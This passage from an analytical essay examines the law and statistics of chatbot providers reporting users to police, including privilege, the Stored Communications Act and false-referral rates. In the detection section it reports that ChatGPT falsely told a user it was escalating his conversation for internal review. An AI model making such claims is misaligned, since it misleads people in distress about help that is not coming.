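His comparison works better for what users type than for what they receive, because an email service does not compose the replies. Providers also already scan chats. Taylor Owen of McGill University says in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) that the public doesn't know how they do it, who does it or on what terms. Geist's own proposal, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, would help the public find out.

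Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants the legislation to cover chatbots but thinks the government would have to define the reporting threshold very narrowly, or companies might share intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, doubts that governments would respect any limit, since they find a new reason to demand data after each tragedy. Osman also cites a survey in which only 40% of Canadians said that businesses respect their privacy rights. The survey is weak evidence that referrals would deter anyone from confiding in chatbots, because people who distrust companies evidently still tell chatbots a great deal.

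### A privilege for AI conversations

Some people want to protect chats with a privilege, a rule that lets someone keep a confidential conversation out of court. Lawyers' clients have long had one, and in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996) the US Supreme Court recognised another for psychotherapy, reasoning that patients will not speak frankly if they expect their words to come up in a lawsuit. Someone who confides in a chatbot as they would in a therapist can make the same argument.

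Sam Altman is the best-known supporter of keeping chats confidential. He raised the idea of "AI privilege" in June 2025, after a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. That September he said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this protection, with exceptions. The company's software would still look for serious misuse, and its staff might review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others.

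Altman's privilege would not stop companies from reporting users to the police, because a privilege controls only what a court may hear. In United States v. Chase (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a psychiatrist who had told the authorities about a patient's threats should not have testified about them at his trial. A similar rule for chatbots would have let Anthropic report the Florida woman who threatened the sheriff's office, but might have kept her messages from a jury. California's psychotherapy privilege is less protective, because it does not apply when the therapist reasonably believes that the patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The Tarasoff court relied on that exception, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

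Users currently have no legal privilege for their chats with AI. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might share their data with the government. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, reaches the same conclusion about Canada. Canadian prosecutors can also use a chat more easily than a confession to a police officer, because they don't have to prove that the user wrote it voluntarily.

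OpenAI would gain commercially from a legal privilege for chats. In the Times suit, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised chats over its privacy objections. The wrongful death suits also depend on chat logs. People who believe their chats are confidential will probably use ChatGPT for more intimate matters and be slower to cancel a subscription.

But a privilege modelled on medicine might disappoint OpenAI. It would belong to the user, so Adam Raine's parents, acting for his estate, could waive it and put his chats before a jury. Doctors and lawyers must also keep their clients' secrets outside court, and cannot use those secrets to improve a product or sell advertising. OpenAI trains its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and its advertising is growing.

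Altman's proposal also fits badly with OpenAI's defence in the Tumbler Ridge suits. He wants the law to treat ChatGPT like a doctor when someone asks for the logs, while the company's lawyers say OpenAI does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. He could reply that a privilege protects the user, whatever duties the company has. Still, the professionals he compares ChatGPT to have duties as well as privileges, and a legislature could reasonably require both of OpenAI.

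### Users whom providers have reported

In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man and former Goldman Sachs analyst began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned to rape, murder and suicide, and he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, which drew on court documents.

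In May federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them thought he was rehearsing and planning, not vaguely venting. The 21-year-old woman had saved screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies. The court withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, so he avoided prison and a felony record, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. The referral probably made the woman safer, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. Her screenshots might have been enough for an arrest if she had gone to the police first.

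Anthropic's referral of the Florida woman who described Claude as her diary is a harder case. Prosecutors charged her under a state law on written threats to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. Constantin reported that she was due in court on 2 November, but no outcome appears to be public. The law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", and her lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court also required prosecutors to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. If she believed nobody would read her chats, she has a plausible defence. Prosecutors would point out that Anthropic's terms allow its staff to read them.

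It is more doubtful that Anthropic's reports to the San Francisco police concerned emergencies. On 29 July a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. According to Focal News, Anthropic went to the police the next day with the user's email address, phone number and billing address. The analyst who spoke to the officers did not think the threat was credible, and the offices were closed that week. Because the report came the day after the threatened attack, it could only document the threat.

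In June, an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and could not reach a human agent wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and told police that he believed the threat, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man says that Anthropic was right to report him but that it never closed his account, which is odd if the company thought he was dangerous. The user who named Anthropic's chief executive in August told a reporter he was embarrassed.

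Anthropic's report on the South Korean user led to a police visit. On 24 November the man, who is in his forties and lives in Namyangju, near Seoul, disliked one of Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up the company's headquarters and ship explosives there as freight. In *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, 김 (2026) reports that the FBI alerted the police, and officers went to his flat eight days after the threat while a special operations unit stood by. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and officers closed the case on the spot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, calls the visit a raid.

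These cases became public because police acted or reporters obtained records, so they may differ a lot from the other referrals, most of which nobody outside the companies has seen.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, with email and rented computer storage in mind. It forbids companies that offer such services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' messages, with several exceptions. The most relevant one allows, but does not oblige, a company to give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide.

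The exception was stricter when Congress added it in 2001 and required a company to reasonably believe there was an immediate danger. In 2002 Congress changed the requirement to a good-faith belief and removed the word "immediate".

A user whose messages a company wrongly disclosed can sue, but must show that the Act covers the service and that the company disclosed the contents knowingly or intentionally. The minimum award is $1,000, though some courts give it only to people who prove an actual loss. A judge can add lawyers' fees and punitive damages. Good faith is part of the emergency exception, and good-faith reliance on a warrant, a court order or permission in a statute is a complete defence.

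In Alexander v. Verizon (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a man whose phone records Verizon had given to a detective. The detective had submitted a form declaring an emergency. A provider that reports a user on its own initiative has no such form, so a court would look at what its reviewers believed. OpenAI could easily defend its report of the Florida man, who had named his target and a deadline. Anthropic would have more difficulty with the July bomb threat, because its analyst did not believe the threat. The company would probably rely instead on an exception for protecting its rights or property, or argue that users consent to disclosure when they accept its terms.

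The emergency exception also covers only American federal, state and local agencies, which excludes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. If the Act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI would need another exception, such as consent, to send a user's messages over the direct line it promised the Canadian government. A provider could instead go through the FBI, as Anthropic did with the South Korean user.

OpenAI's looser referral criteria add to this difficulty, because the vaguer a plan is, the harder it is to say that the police needed the chats without delay.

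### Judge Corley's order

OpenAI asked Judge Corley to seal the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats, citing the Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. She rejected all three arguments in her order of 3 December. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She called the reference to provincial privacy law "vague" and said no person or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending. She said a blanket order would be "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

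The plaintiffs wanted to black out possible sexual content. Corley refused that too, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health are a central issue in the cases.

Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, she also found that the company had not shown that it was unable to consent to the disclosure itself. Both findings are narrow, because they rest on OpenAI's failure to give the compelling reasons required of a party that wants to keep court records secret. Corley did not hold that the Act can never cover a chatbot, and other judges are free to disagree with her. Lee concludes more broadly that chats are company records in which users cannot claim the same privacy interest. That goes too far, because the user in this case was dead, her words were already in the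 news, and they were evidence in a lawsuit over eight killings.

Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the Act covers conversations with chatbots. It applies to services that carry messages between people and to services that store or process customers' data. A ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own software, not to another person. The rules on storage apply only if the company has no right to look at the data for purposes other than storage or processing, and OpenAI reviews chats and may train on them. Even if the Act does apply, it lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. OpenAI is arguably the recipient of everything a user tells ChatGPT, and if so, the Act does very little to stop the company from disclosing chats.

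If the Act does not apply, a provider can call the police without an emergency. It could report a user earlier, on weaker evidence, and directly to a foreign force. OpenAI could also no longer say that federal law stopped it from reporting the threat in June 2025, when it decided that the danger was not immediate. A wrongly reported user would lose the federal claim and have to rely on state law and the company's own promises.

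The change would affect far more people than the users providers report. Courts have generally read the Act as barring parties to civil suits from subpoenaing companies for the contents of users' emails and private messages. Without that bar, a spouse in a divorce or an employer in a dispute could ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over someone's chats. Judges could still refuse requests that were irrelevant or too broad, but users would lose their main statutory protection.

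The Act also sets many of the rules under which American police obtain stored messages. Without it, users would depend on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and on policies like OpenAI's promise to insist on a warrant. The Fourth Amendment ordinarily does not apply when a private company volunteers what it has found. Canadian law is stricter. In R. v. Cole (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed a warrant to search a teacher's work laptop, even though his employer had given it to them. Lee sees a strong argument that the Charter protects conversations with chatbots like other private information, though she knows of no Canadian appeals court that has decided the question. A provider could probably still alert the Canadian police to a threat, but officers might need a judge's permission to read the full log unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

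### Contracts, wiretaps and defamation

A user could also sue for breach of contract, relying on the provider's privacy policy. American courts disagree about whether such a policy is a contract, and the user would have to prove a breach and, usually, a financial loss. Breach is hard to prove because the policies reserve a right to disclose. Under Anthropic's clause, the dispute would be about whether the company believed in good faith that disclosure was reasonably necessary. The analyst's doubts about the July bomb threat would help the user in that case, though Anthropic could also cite its right to protect its own staff and property. Damages might be small too. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

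The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises without showing that anyone lost money. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online therapy service, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the agency accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. A provider that advertised its chats as confidential and then reported users would take a similar risk. Such a promise can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone.

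Because wiretap claims concern the scanning of chats, even users who were never reported could bring them, probably as a class action. Federal law forbids companies to intercept communications but generally lets a party to a conversation record it. A chatbot provider would argue that it is a party because its software writes the replies. California, by contrast, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, and it allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss.

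Users would have a better chance against an outside contractor that scans chats for a provider. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), a federal judge in California let callers sue over Google software that processed their calls to other companies' customer-service lines, because they had alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Federal law protects a company that relied in good faith on a court order or a statute. In California the main defence is consent, so providers have a strong reason to describe their scanning in their terms.

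A user could sue for defamation if the provider told the police something false that damaged their reputation. Sending the user's exact words is fairly safe. The risk comes from what reviewers add, such as describing a novelist's draft as a plan or naming the account's owner when somebody else typed the message. California law protects people who report others to the police unless they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In Florida, the user generally has to prove express malice, meaning that the main motive was a wish to harm them. A merely careless reviewer would usually be safe in both states.

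California's protection also blocks most other tort claims over a report, including negligence. A user injured by officers during a mistaken visit would therefore face the same obstacle, and a provider that reports in good faith faces fairly little legal risk under American law.

### Data protection law in Europe and Canada

European providers have less freedom to scan chats. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, including scanning. Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A message about wanting to die reveals information about the writer's health. The company may process it with the user's explicit consent, or under certain laws that serve a substantial public interest. It may also process it to protect someone's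 life, but only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent. Most suicidal users are able to consent, so it is unclear whether a provider may legally scan for suicidal talk and alert someone without asking first.

A threat to kill someone else does not by itself count as sensitive data. The regulation's preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest of the company, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. An AI privilege that came with a doctor's duty of secrecy could therefore make it unlawful in Europe to report the threats that Altman would exempt. Chats also mix sensitive data with other data, so a man who describes a murder plan may mention his depression in the same message.

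The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store information for users to tell the police when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life. If that rule covers chatbots, a provider would have a clear legal ground for reporting the crime, though not necessarily for the scanning that uncovered it.

Users can sue under the GDPR for financial loss or distress. They have to prove that a breach caused them damage, but the EU's highest court held in 2023 that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Good faith is a weak defence to a user's claim, because the company has to prove that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. It helps more against a fine, because the regulator must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

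Canadian federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must promptly notify, in writing, the person whose information it disclosed. Telling a suspect about a referral could defeat its purpose, so a provider might prefer to rely on a separate rule that lets companies report suspected crimes. Lee reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is seeking the Tumbler Ridge logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report.

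### Why reported users have not sued

As of early December 2026, no user appears to have sued a provider over a referral. The people in the known cases are unlikely to sue. The man in Palm Beach County pleaded guilty, the woman in Florida has a criminal case to fight first, and the man in Oklahoma agrees with Anthropic's decision. The South Korean user may have the best grievance, but his case is only days old, and he wrote that he would blow up a building.

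Some disputes may also never appear in court records, because OpenAI's terms send most claims by American consumers to arbitration, which is private.

The cost of a lawsuit probably deters people too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures, and Google's software flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to give the account back. He told The New York Times that he had looked into suing Google and decided it was probably not worth $7,000. A federal statute also protects companies from most suits over reports of suspected child abuse images, though no equivalent statute covers reports of violent threats.

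## Would a duty to report work?

American law mostly protects companies that report in good faith, so a provider under a duty to report would lose little by reporting too many people. The excess reports would burden harmless users and the police, and the size of that burden depends on how well providers can identify dangerous users. The benefit of the duty depends on whether providers would keep looking for threats once knowing about one made them liable.

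### Why most referrals would be false

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The provider's software flags 90 of the 100. It wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other users, but that is still about 100,000 people. Reviewers read all the flagged chats and refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 5% of the flagged harmless users to the police. The police therefore receive referrals for 72 attackers and about 5,000 harmless users, or about 70 false referrals for each true one.

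These figures are illustrative. The ratio is poor because attackers are so rare, even though the reviewers in the example dismiss 95% of the harmless users.

Suppose the provider refers only people who name a victim and describe a concrete plan. If half of the 72 attackers do both, but only 2% of the 5,000 harmless users do, the ratio of harmless users to attackers among those referred falls to about three to one.

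| Stage | Attackers | Harmless users | Harmless users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the chatbot | 100 | about 1 billion | about 10 million |
| Software flags the chat | 90 | 100,000 | about 1,100 |
| Reviewers refer any credible threat | 72 | 5,000 | about 70 |
| Reviewers refer only named victims and concrete plans | 36 | 100 | about 3 |

The narrower rule spares 4,900 harmless people from being reported, but the provider fails to report 64 of the 100 attackers. Jesse Van Rootselaar might have gone unreported under this rule, since OpenAI says her chats in June 2025 showed no credible or imminent planning. When OpenAI stopped requiring a target, means and timing, it moved from the last row of the table towards the broader rule in the row above.

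Whether 70 to 1 is too high depends on what happens after a referral. If two officers visit, talk for an hour and leave, stopping even a few massacres might justify 5,000 wasted visits around the world. The harm is much greater if a harmless person goes to jail. Rijo notes that after his 54 days in custody, the Brazilian farmer who denies planning to kill his son left with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy.

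The ratio also depends on what kind of violence the provider is looking for. Mass shooters are extremely rare, but people who mean to hurt a partner or relative are much more common. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning serious violence of any kind, the same software and reviewers would produce 7,200 true referrals and 5,000 false ones. The two cases that OpenAI has presented as successes, the farmer's and a cyberstalking case in Florida, fit this pattern because each concerned a particular victim.

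The former Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend would have met even the narrow rule. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he had noted her hobbies and the places she went, and planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, though his lawyer later said he owned no guns. A false detail does not make a threat harmless, but a reviewer cannot check such details from the chat.

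### How well software and reviewers do

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is very generous. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial service that scans messages for harm. In one run, the service caught 90.5% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. In a later run, a newer release that was also told the type of conversation caught 94.3% but wrongly flagged 2.4%. The 2,332 test cases were in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and covered other harms besides violence. If the lower error rate held for a billion users, the software would flag 16 million harmless people. If reviewers then referred 5% of them, that would be 800,000 people, about 11,000 for each attacker.

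*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on real conversations, but for risk of suicide and self-harm, not violence. The conversations came from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided, and found risk in six. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six, along with five others. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations, yet nearly half of its flags were false. Six cases are too few to show that it would rarely miss one, and the paper's range for the share it catches runs from 54% to 100%.

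About one conversation in 100 in that sample involved risk. In the invented example, one user in 10 million is planning an attack, so almost every flag from a judge with the same error rate would be wrong.

A stricter threshold appears to have reduced false alarms in the same study. The researchers ran the judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, they sent clinicians every conversation it had flagged at least once, except those that Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught. The clinicians confirmed 45 of 276 (16%). In December, the researchers required at least three flags out of four, and the clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 (51%). The batches came from different months, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

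Reviewers and software must also recognise when violent words are not a threat. The codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excludes video games, fiction, role-play and metaphor when labelling messages in which a chatbot helps or encourages a user to commit violence. A provider that applied the same exclusions to users' messages would avoid reporting novelists, but it might also overlook an attacker who rehearses in fiction. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Van Rootselaar.

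Some people hide what they mean. One Ash user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which red meant "about to do it". The safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. Somebody planning a murder has more reason to hide their meaning than somebody asking for help, and a well-publicised duty to report would give them another reason.

Other conversations are easy to find because the provider can scan what its own chatbot writes and does not have to guess the user's intentions. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, the Canadian with the mathematical theory. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which Adler calls a false promise.

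Flagging a dangerous chat does not help if nobody acts on it in time. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts meant for parents of suicidal teenagers had not reached them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the group that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages is tiny and cannot keep up. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flagged chats would take nearly 17,000 hours to read, or about nine people working for a year. If the software flagged that many every week, the provider would need almost 500 reviewers. OpenAI could easily afford that, so a duty that punished slow review might help with this part of the problem.

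### Predicting who will act

A reviewer who decides that a user is serious must still predict whether the user will act. Lior concedes that therapists struggle to predict this, and doubts that moderators would do better.

Evidence suggests that clinicians predict violence a little better than their reputation implies. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Among patients whose clinicians had worried that they would be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of a matched group who had caused no such concern. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance for men but not for women.

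Structured checklists do somewhat better. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of risk-assessment tools covering nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. When the tools designed for violence rated someone as moderate or high risk, they were typically right about 41% of the time. But about a quarter of the people in these studies went on to offend. If only one in 10 million did, almost every warning from equally accurate tools would be false.

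A specific threat is better evidence than a general impression of dangerousness. Researchers in Australia followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for violence, but only 3% had killed anyone. A provider that reports credible death threats would therefore often identify users who are violent, but few who are about to commit murder. Police can also do something useful about the broader risk of violence, though OpenAI's word "imminent" does not describe that risk.

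School attackers often tell somebody beforehand. A 2002 study by the Secret Service and the Department of Education found that in 81% of 37 attacks on American schools, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. People who want providers to report can fairly argue that attackers now also say such things to chatbots. However, the researchers studied only actual attacks, so they could not say how many students talked the same way and never attacked anyone. The ratio of true to false referrals depends on that number.

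### Suicide and psychosis

OpenAI has not published how often users discuss violence, but it has published estimates for other kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups. OpenAI warns that these initial estimates may change as its methods do.

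With a billion weekly users, those rates would mean that 1.5 million people show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania every week. If users killed themselves at the world's average rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, roughly 1,700 would die each week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT beforehand, more than 800 users would have shown signs of suicidal planning for each death. Many of the others would still be in danger, because attempts are far more common than deaths. But no police force or crisis service could visit 1.5 million people a week, and a police visit can go badly for someone in crisis.

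OpenAI explains the difficulty by comparing it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones", and a company that wants to catch most of the real cases has to accept some false alarms. The experts it asked to grade ChatGPT's replies to such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, but they probably wouldn't have found it easier to agree on which users were in danger.

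Signs of psychosis would be an especially poor reason to call the police. Most people with psychosis are never violent, and the 700,000 in this calculation would far outnumber the 100 attackers. A duty that covered threats of violence but treated suicidal and psychotic users as people who need help would avoid most of this problem. OpenAI already makes roughly this distinction. Its April statement also announced that adults would be able to choose a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support. This resembles Lior's proposal for emergency contacts, and a false alarm does much less harm if it goes to a friend the user chose.

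### What happens to mass reports

The closest existing law is 18 U.S.C. 2258A, the federal statute that requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The duty applies only when a company actually knows of the material. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. The law also shields companies from most lawsuits over these reports, so reporting too much is much safer for them than reporting too little.

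The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened. Twelve companies had this problem in more than half their reports, including Character Technologies and xAI, which both run chatbots, though NCMEC says xAI's reports have improved this year.

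Reports about AI have been worse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse material in data for training its models, and none of Amazon's reports contained anything that investigators could act on. Companies also often leave out facts they are in the best position to know, such as whether a picture is AI-generated. Without that fact, an investigator may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labelled just over 11,000 of the files they reported as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

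The police cannot follow up every report they receive. In 2024, researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory said that NCMEC's technology needed to improve, and The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle* said the organisation was already struggling to follow up on reports. The researchers cited estimates that only 5% to 8% of reports in the US led to an arrest. One report can lead to the rescue of several children, so a low arrest rate does not make the system a failure, but it does mean that bad reports take time away from good ones.

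When a report warns of violence, failing to act on it can soon be fatal. In January 2018 a woman called the FBI's national tip line to say that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The staff never passed the call to the FBI's Miami office, and in February Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The caller knew Cruz and gave his name, whereas a chatbot provider's report might contain only an email address and two weeks of angry messages.

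Emily Laidlaw, the University of Calgary law professor who wants a narrow threshold in Canada, makes the same point about capacity. She said of a rule covering every suspicion that police "don't have the capacity to receive all of that", according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). But she thinks companies with real concerns should go to the police even if a threat is not imminent, a standard that would have covered Van Rootselaar. Her position is harder to write into a statute than a duty to report everything or no duty at all.

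A legal duty to report leads companies to report more, but the available figures show much less about whether it makes children safer. By its published counts for 2026, OpenAI reports to the CyberTipline, as the law requires, about 300 times as often as it refers violence to the police. Much of that gap exists because software can match a known image by its fingerprint with very few mistakes, and nothing equivalent exists for a death threat. But after Congress extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking in 2024, NCMEC says, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323% in 2025. NCMEC treats the rise in trafficking reports as a truer picture of the crime, but it does not publish how many reports of either kind led to an arrest or protected a child.

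### The incentive not to know

If a provider is liable only for threats it knows about, it can reduce its liability by scanning fewer chats, employing fewer reviewers, or deleting chats after a few days. Deletion would harm detection the most. Google's software flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account over five weeks, and OpenAI's flagged Adam Raine's messages for months. A system that kept chats for only 72 hours could not have detected either pattern.

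Encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app because the model needs the unencrypted text to answer a message. One way around this is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests on servers designed so that Apple's staff cannot see them. A provider that did the same for a chatbot could truthfully say that it knew nothing about any user's plans, and it could advertise the privacy to customers. The chatbot could still refuse to help with an attack or suggest a crisis line, but the company's staff would not see the conversation and so could not report it to the police.

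Companies' behaviour under section 2258A is mixed evidence on whether a reporting duty triggered by knowledge would discourage them from looking. The statute does not require anyone to monitor users or search for abuse material, so a company that never looks has nothing to report. Yet many of the largest companies do search. NCMEC shares digital fingerprints of known images with 78 companies that use them voluntarily. OpenAI went further in November by releasing a tool that helps others detect such material, as it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

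The law requiring companies to report child sexual abuse material has not made all of them look for it. Of more than 2,000 companies registered to report, just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of all company reports. Some of the others may have had nothing to find. But Apple, which abandoned a plan to scan photos stored in its cloud service, sent only 267 reports in 2023, while Meta's services sent more than 30 million. After Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default, total reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of that fall came from companies combining related reports. Meta said it was encrypting chats to protect privacy, not to avoid reporting, but the law did nothing to discourage the encryption.

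Companies probably have a stronger incentive not to look for threats of violence than not to look for abuse images, for two reasons. First, a company that searches for abuse images faces a fine of known size, and only if it wilfully fails to report what it finds, while a provider that flags a killer's chats and misjudges them could face dozens of wrongful death suits, as OpenAI now does over Tumbler Ridge. If a company had no reviewers, none of them could recommend calling the police, and its executives could not overrule that advice. Second, scanning for threats produces many more doubtful cases than matching images does, and each of them could later look like negligence.

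But providers have their own reasons to scan. They want to keep out people who build weapons or run scams, and OpenAI would look very bad if it stopped checking for threats after a school shooting. A company that stopped scanning might also lose a different kind of lawsuit. Joshi argues that ChatGPT should have raised the alarm by itself before the Florida State University shooting, and that argument would be stronger against a provider that had stopped scanning.

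Lior replies that courts would probably not accept wilful blindness, given how clear it is that serious harm can occur. This reply is stronger against a company that sees a flag and tells its staff not to open the chat than against one that never scans. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Every large provider must know that some of its users are planning violence, but one that has not scanned their chats has no belief about any particular user. To find it wilfully blind, a court would have to treat its general awareness as enough.

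The narrow duty to report that Lior (2026) proposes in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* would arise only after humans had reviewed a flagged chat. This is sensible for accuracy, since it keeps unread flags away from the police. But it makes the problem worse in one way, because a company could avoid the duty by removing its reviewers, who are the best protection harmless users have.

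Congress could instead require providers to search, which section 2258A does not do. But a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment, and a defendant could then ask a judge to exclude whatever it found without a warrant. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but no Google employee had looked at. If the same reasoning applied to chats, officers would need a warrant or an emergency to read chats that a provider's software had flagged but no employee had read.

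A clear duty can also protect the people who carry it, which would give them less reason to avoid it. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* covers 70 appeals over therapists' duty to protect between 1985 and 2006, of which only six involved verdicts for the plaintiff. Statutes that required a warning appeared to protect clinicians best, while those that permitted one accounted for seven of the 17 cases that appeals courts sent back for further proceedings. Therapists know what to do under a mandatory statute and can prove they did it. Appeals are a small and unusual sample, since most disputes settle or end earlier. Still, a provider's lawyers might well prefer a fixed rule to a jury's idea of what was reasonable.

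### Whether duty-to-warn laws have saved lives

The best-known study of the laws that followed Tarasoff suggests that they backfired. Because states adopted different rules at different times, Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law with the trend in other states, which removes lasting differences between states. He concluded that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. His explanation is that some patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence because they know a therapist may have to report them.

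An effect this large is hard to believe. People with serious mental illness commit perhaps a tenth of American homicides, and many of them are not in treatment when they do it. For a law about therapists to raise total homicides by 5%, it would have to increase killings by this group by about half. Edwards reports that his result held up under different specifications and falsification tests. But states did not adopt these laws at random, and homicide rates moved sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to psychiatry, including the crack trade. If a state passed its law just before such a rise, the law would appear to have caused it.

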